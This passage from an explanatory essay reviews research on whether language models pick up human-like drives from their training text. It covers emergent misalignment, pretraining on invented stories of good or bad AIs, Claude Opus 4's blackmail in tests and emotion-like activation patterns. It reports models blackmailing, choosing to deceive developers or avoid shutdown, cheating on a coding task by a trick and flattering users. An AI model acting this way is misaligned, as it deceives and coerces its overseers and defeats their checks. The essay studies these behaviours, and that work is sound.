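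They then trained models on the documents themselves, which mostly failed to make the models misbehave. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material raised the rate to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for questions and answers based on random documents. Training on text about villains evidently isn't enough to make an assistant act like one. A possible explanation is that bad training attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. Harmful answers would do this because the assistant gives them, whereas the villain in a novel is someone else. But Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing raised the rate.

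Something similar may have happened in a released product. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a short period when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. MechaHitler is a villain from a 1992 video game, so the name came from human culture, whatever caused the episode.

The usual tests for emergent misalignment invite talk of domination. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, about five of which concerned power, including one that asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. The misconduct also varies from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training can help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. This fits the idea that training brings out tendencies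 the model already had.

### Changing what a model reads

All of these experiments started with a model already trained on internet text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* and varied the text about AI in the training data. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

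The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had filtered out most documents about AI, including those about evil machines in fiction. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, making up about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved badly in one set of invented documents and well in the other. Both sets included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

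Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them an act such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| What the model read about AI | Chose the bad option, article scenarios | Chose the bad option, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
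| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. They worked better than removing text about AI. In many of the examples, the AI considers the bad option and rejects it, so the model reads about temptation and restraint together.

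The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would produce the bad option half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. The extra documents did not change the results on the textbook scenarios. Each condition also had only one training run, because a run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip.

Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given extra good examples. The model given extra bad examples throughout training did slightly better than the ordinary one. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that bad examples make the finished assistant worse, but this happened only when the researchers added them late. Tice and colleagues suggest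 that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The experiment tests how writing about machines, rather than writing about people, influences a model. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI, yet it still chose the bad option in 22 to 31 per cent of cases. It might have learned from human stories that people cling to life and power, or it might have been a small model guessing at unfamiliar questions. Testing this properly would mean removing text about human ambition and fear of death from the training data, which would eliminate most history and literature.

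### Where Claude's blackmail came from

In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the blackmail in its tests of Claude Opus 4 came originally from internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Post-training at the time had made the problem neither worse nor better, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Next Web (2026) gives a version of the role-play reading, in which no goal lies behind the behaviour.

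The explanation is plausible, and Tice's results with filtered text give it some support. A direct test would compare two versions of Claude, one of them trained without such stories, but Anthropic has not reported such a test. Its evidence comes mainly from remedies. Training on chats in which Claude advises users about ethical dilemmas reduced the harmful behaviour to zero in tests like the blackmail one. Fictional stories about admirable AIs also helped, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results show that text can change the behaviour, but they don't establish where it came from, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

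The ethical-advice result is still good evidence for the persona selection account. In the training data Claude only gave advice, while in the tests it faced a dilemma itself and had to act, using tools. Learning to recommend good conduct apparently made the character behave better. By contrast, Anthropic found that training on scenarios very similar to the blackmail test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve performance on a broader assessment. In later work, Anthropic still found concerning behaviour in other simulated settings, so stopping the blackmail has not removed every tendency behind it.

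### Emotions that nobody designed

Shermer based his version of the objection on the fact that nobody has designed emotions into computers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that a language model can acquire something that works partly like emotion without anyone designing it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of activity associated with each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other text where those emotions fit the context. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the activity changed with the dose, though the wording was otherwise almost identical.

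The patterns also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over a rival half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

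Sofroniew and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, report that such patterns influence how often the model cheats on tasks, flatters users or resorts to blackmail. According to The Decoder, the blackmail test used an earlier, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way. The Decoder also describes a programming task that the model could pass only by a trick. The "desperate" pattern grew steadily stronger as the model tried and failed to solve the task without the trick.

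Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything. They also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the network's activity. The patterns reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, although the model can draw on earlier parts of the conversation. A pattern that changes with each passage of text is a weaker basis for a persistent goal than an animal's fear, which keeps the animal alert after the lion is out of sight.

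### Whether anything lies behind the character

If the assistant's character explains everything a model does, developers can make the model safe by giving it a good character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much it explains. At one extreme, the underlying network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. Between these extremes, a network might learn to choose among characters. For example, a model trained to hold people's attention could switch to whichever character a user found most engaging, even if none of them wanted attention.

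One of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the sentence announcing the result. It gave the harmless outcome 88 per cent of the time and the harmful one 1 per cent. In similar tests, the same model before post-training generally gave each outcome a probability of about half. The assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice. This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the character's traits affect everything the network writes.

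Critics expect the character to matter less as training changes. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reasoning models do better than older ones because they do something different from simulating a persona. It also argues that Claude learns so differently from a person that, if it became superintelligent, its values would not develop as human values do. Marks and colleagues accept part of this. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human text, as it has in chess and Go, and they think much more of it could make models less like characters. But they didn't notice the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially increased post-training.

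### What imitation changes for each side

The fact that machines did not evolve doesn't show that they will lack human drives, because they might learn those drives by imitating human text. Boudry concedes most of this when he accepts that language models can reproduce human vices. Hillis predicted that machines would be hungry for power "like us" without giving a mechanism, and imitation is now a possible one. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about assistants in human terms, and they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania and resentment. These experiments provide evidence of such traits in language models, so expecting them on that basis isn't projection.

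Human writing also shows patience, kindness and respect for rules, and developers try to select for those qualities. This supports Pinker's example of women, because a model trained on human writing could pick up women's relative peacefulness, as well as men's aggression, without the evolutionary history behind either.

Imitation also poses a problem for Soares's view that training will produce alien drives. If a model's goals come mainly from human characters, they should be closer to ours than he predicts. That would make some of his scenarios less likely, but a powerful model with human motives could still be dangerous, as human tyrants have been.

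Drives learned this way have so far been fairly easy to correct. Wang and colleagues trained a model on only 200 harmless examples and eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But a model this easy to repair may be easy to damage again. Training on a few thousand wrong answers about cars or health undid much of GPT-4o's safety training, and anyone can retrain an open-weights model. Tice's good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

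Nobody has repeated these pretraining experiments on a model as capable as today's best models. The models that Tice trained could only choose between two written options, so their answers show which action a model favours, but not whether it would pursue that action through days of work with real tools. A larger model might understand its developers' wishes better and follow them, or it might portray an ambitious character more competently.
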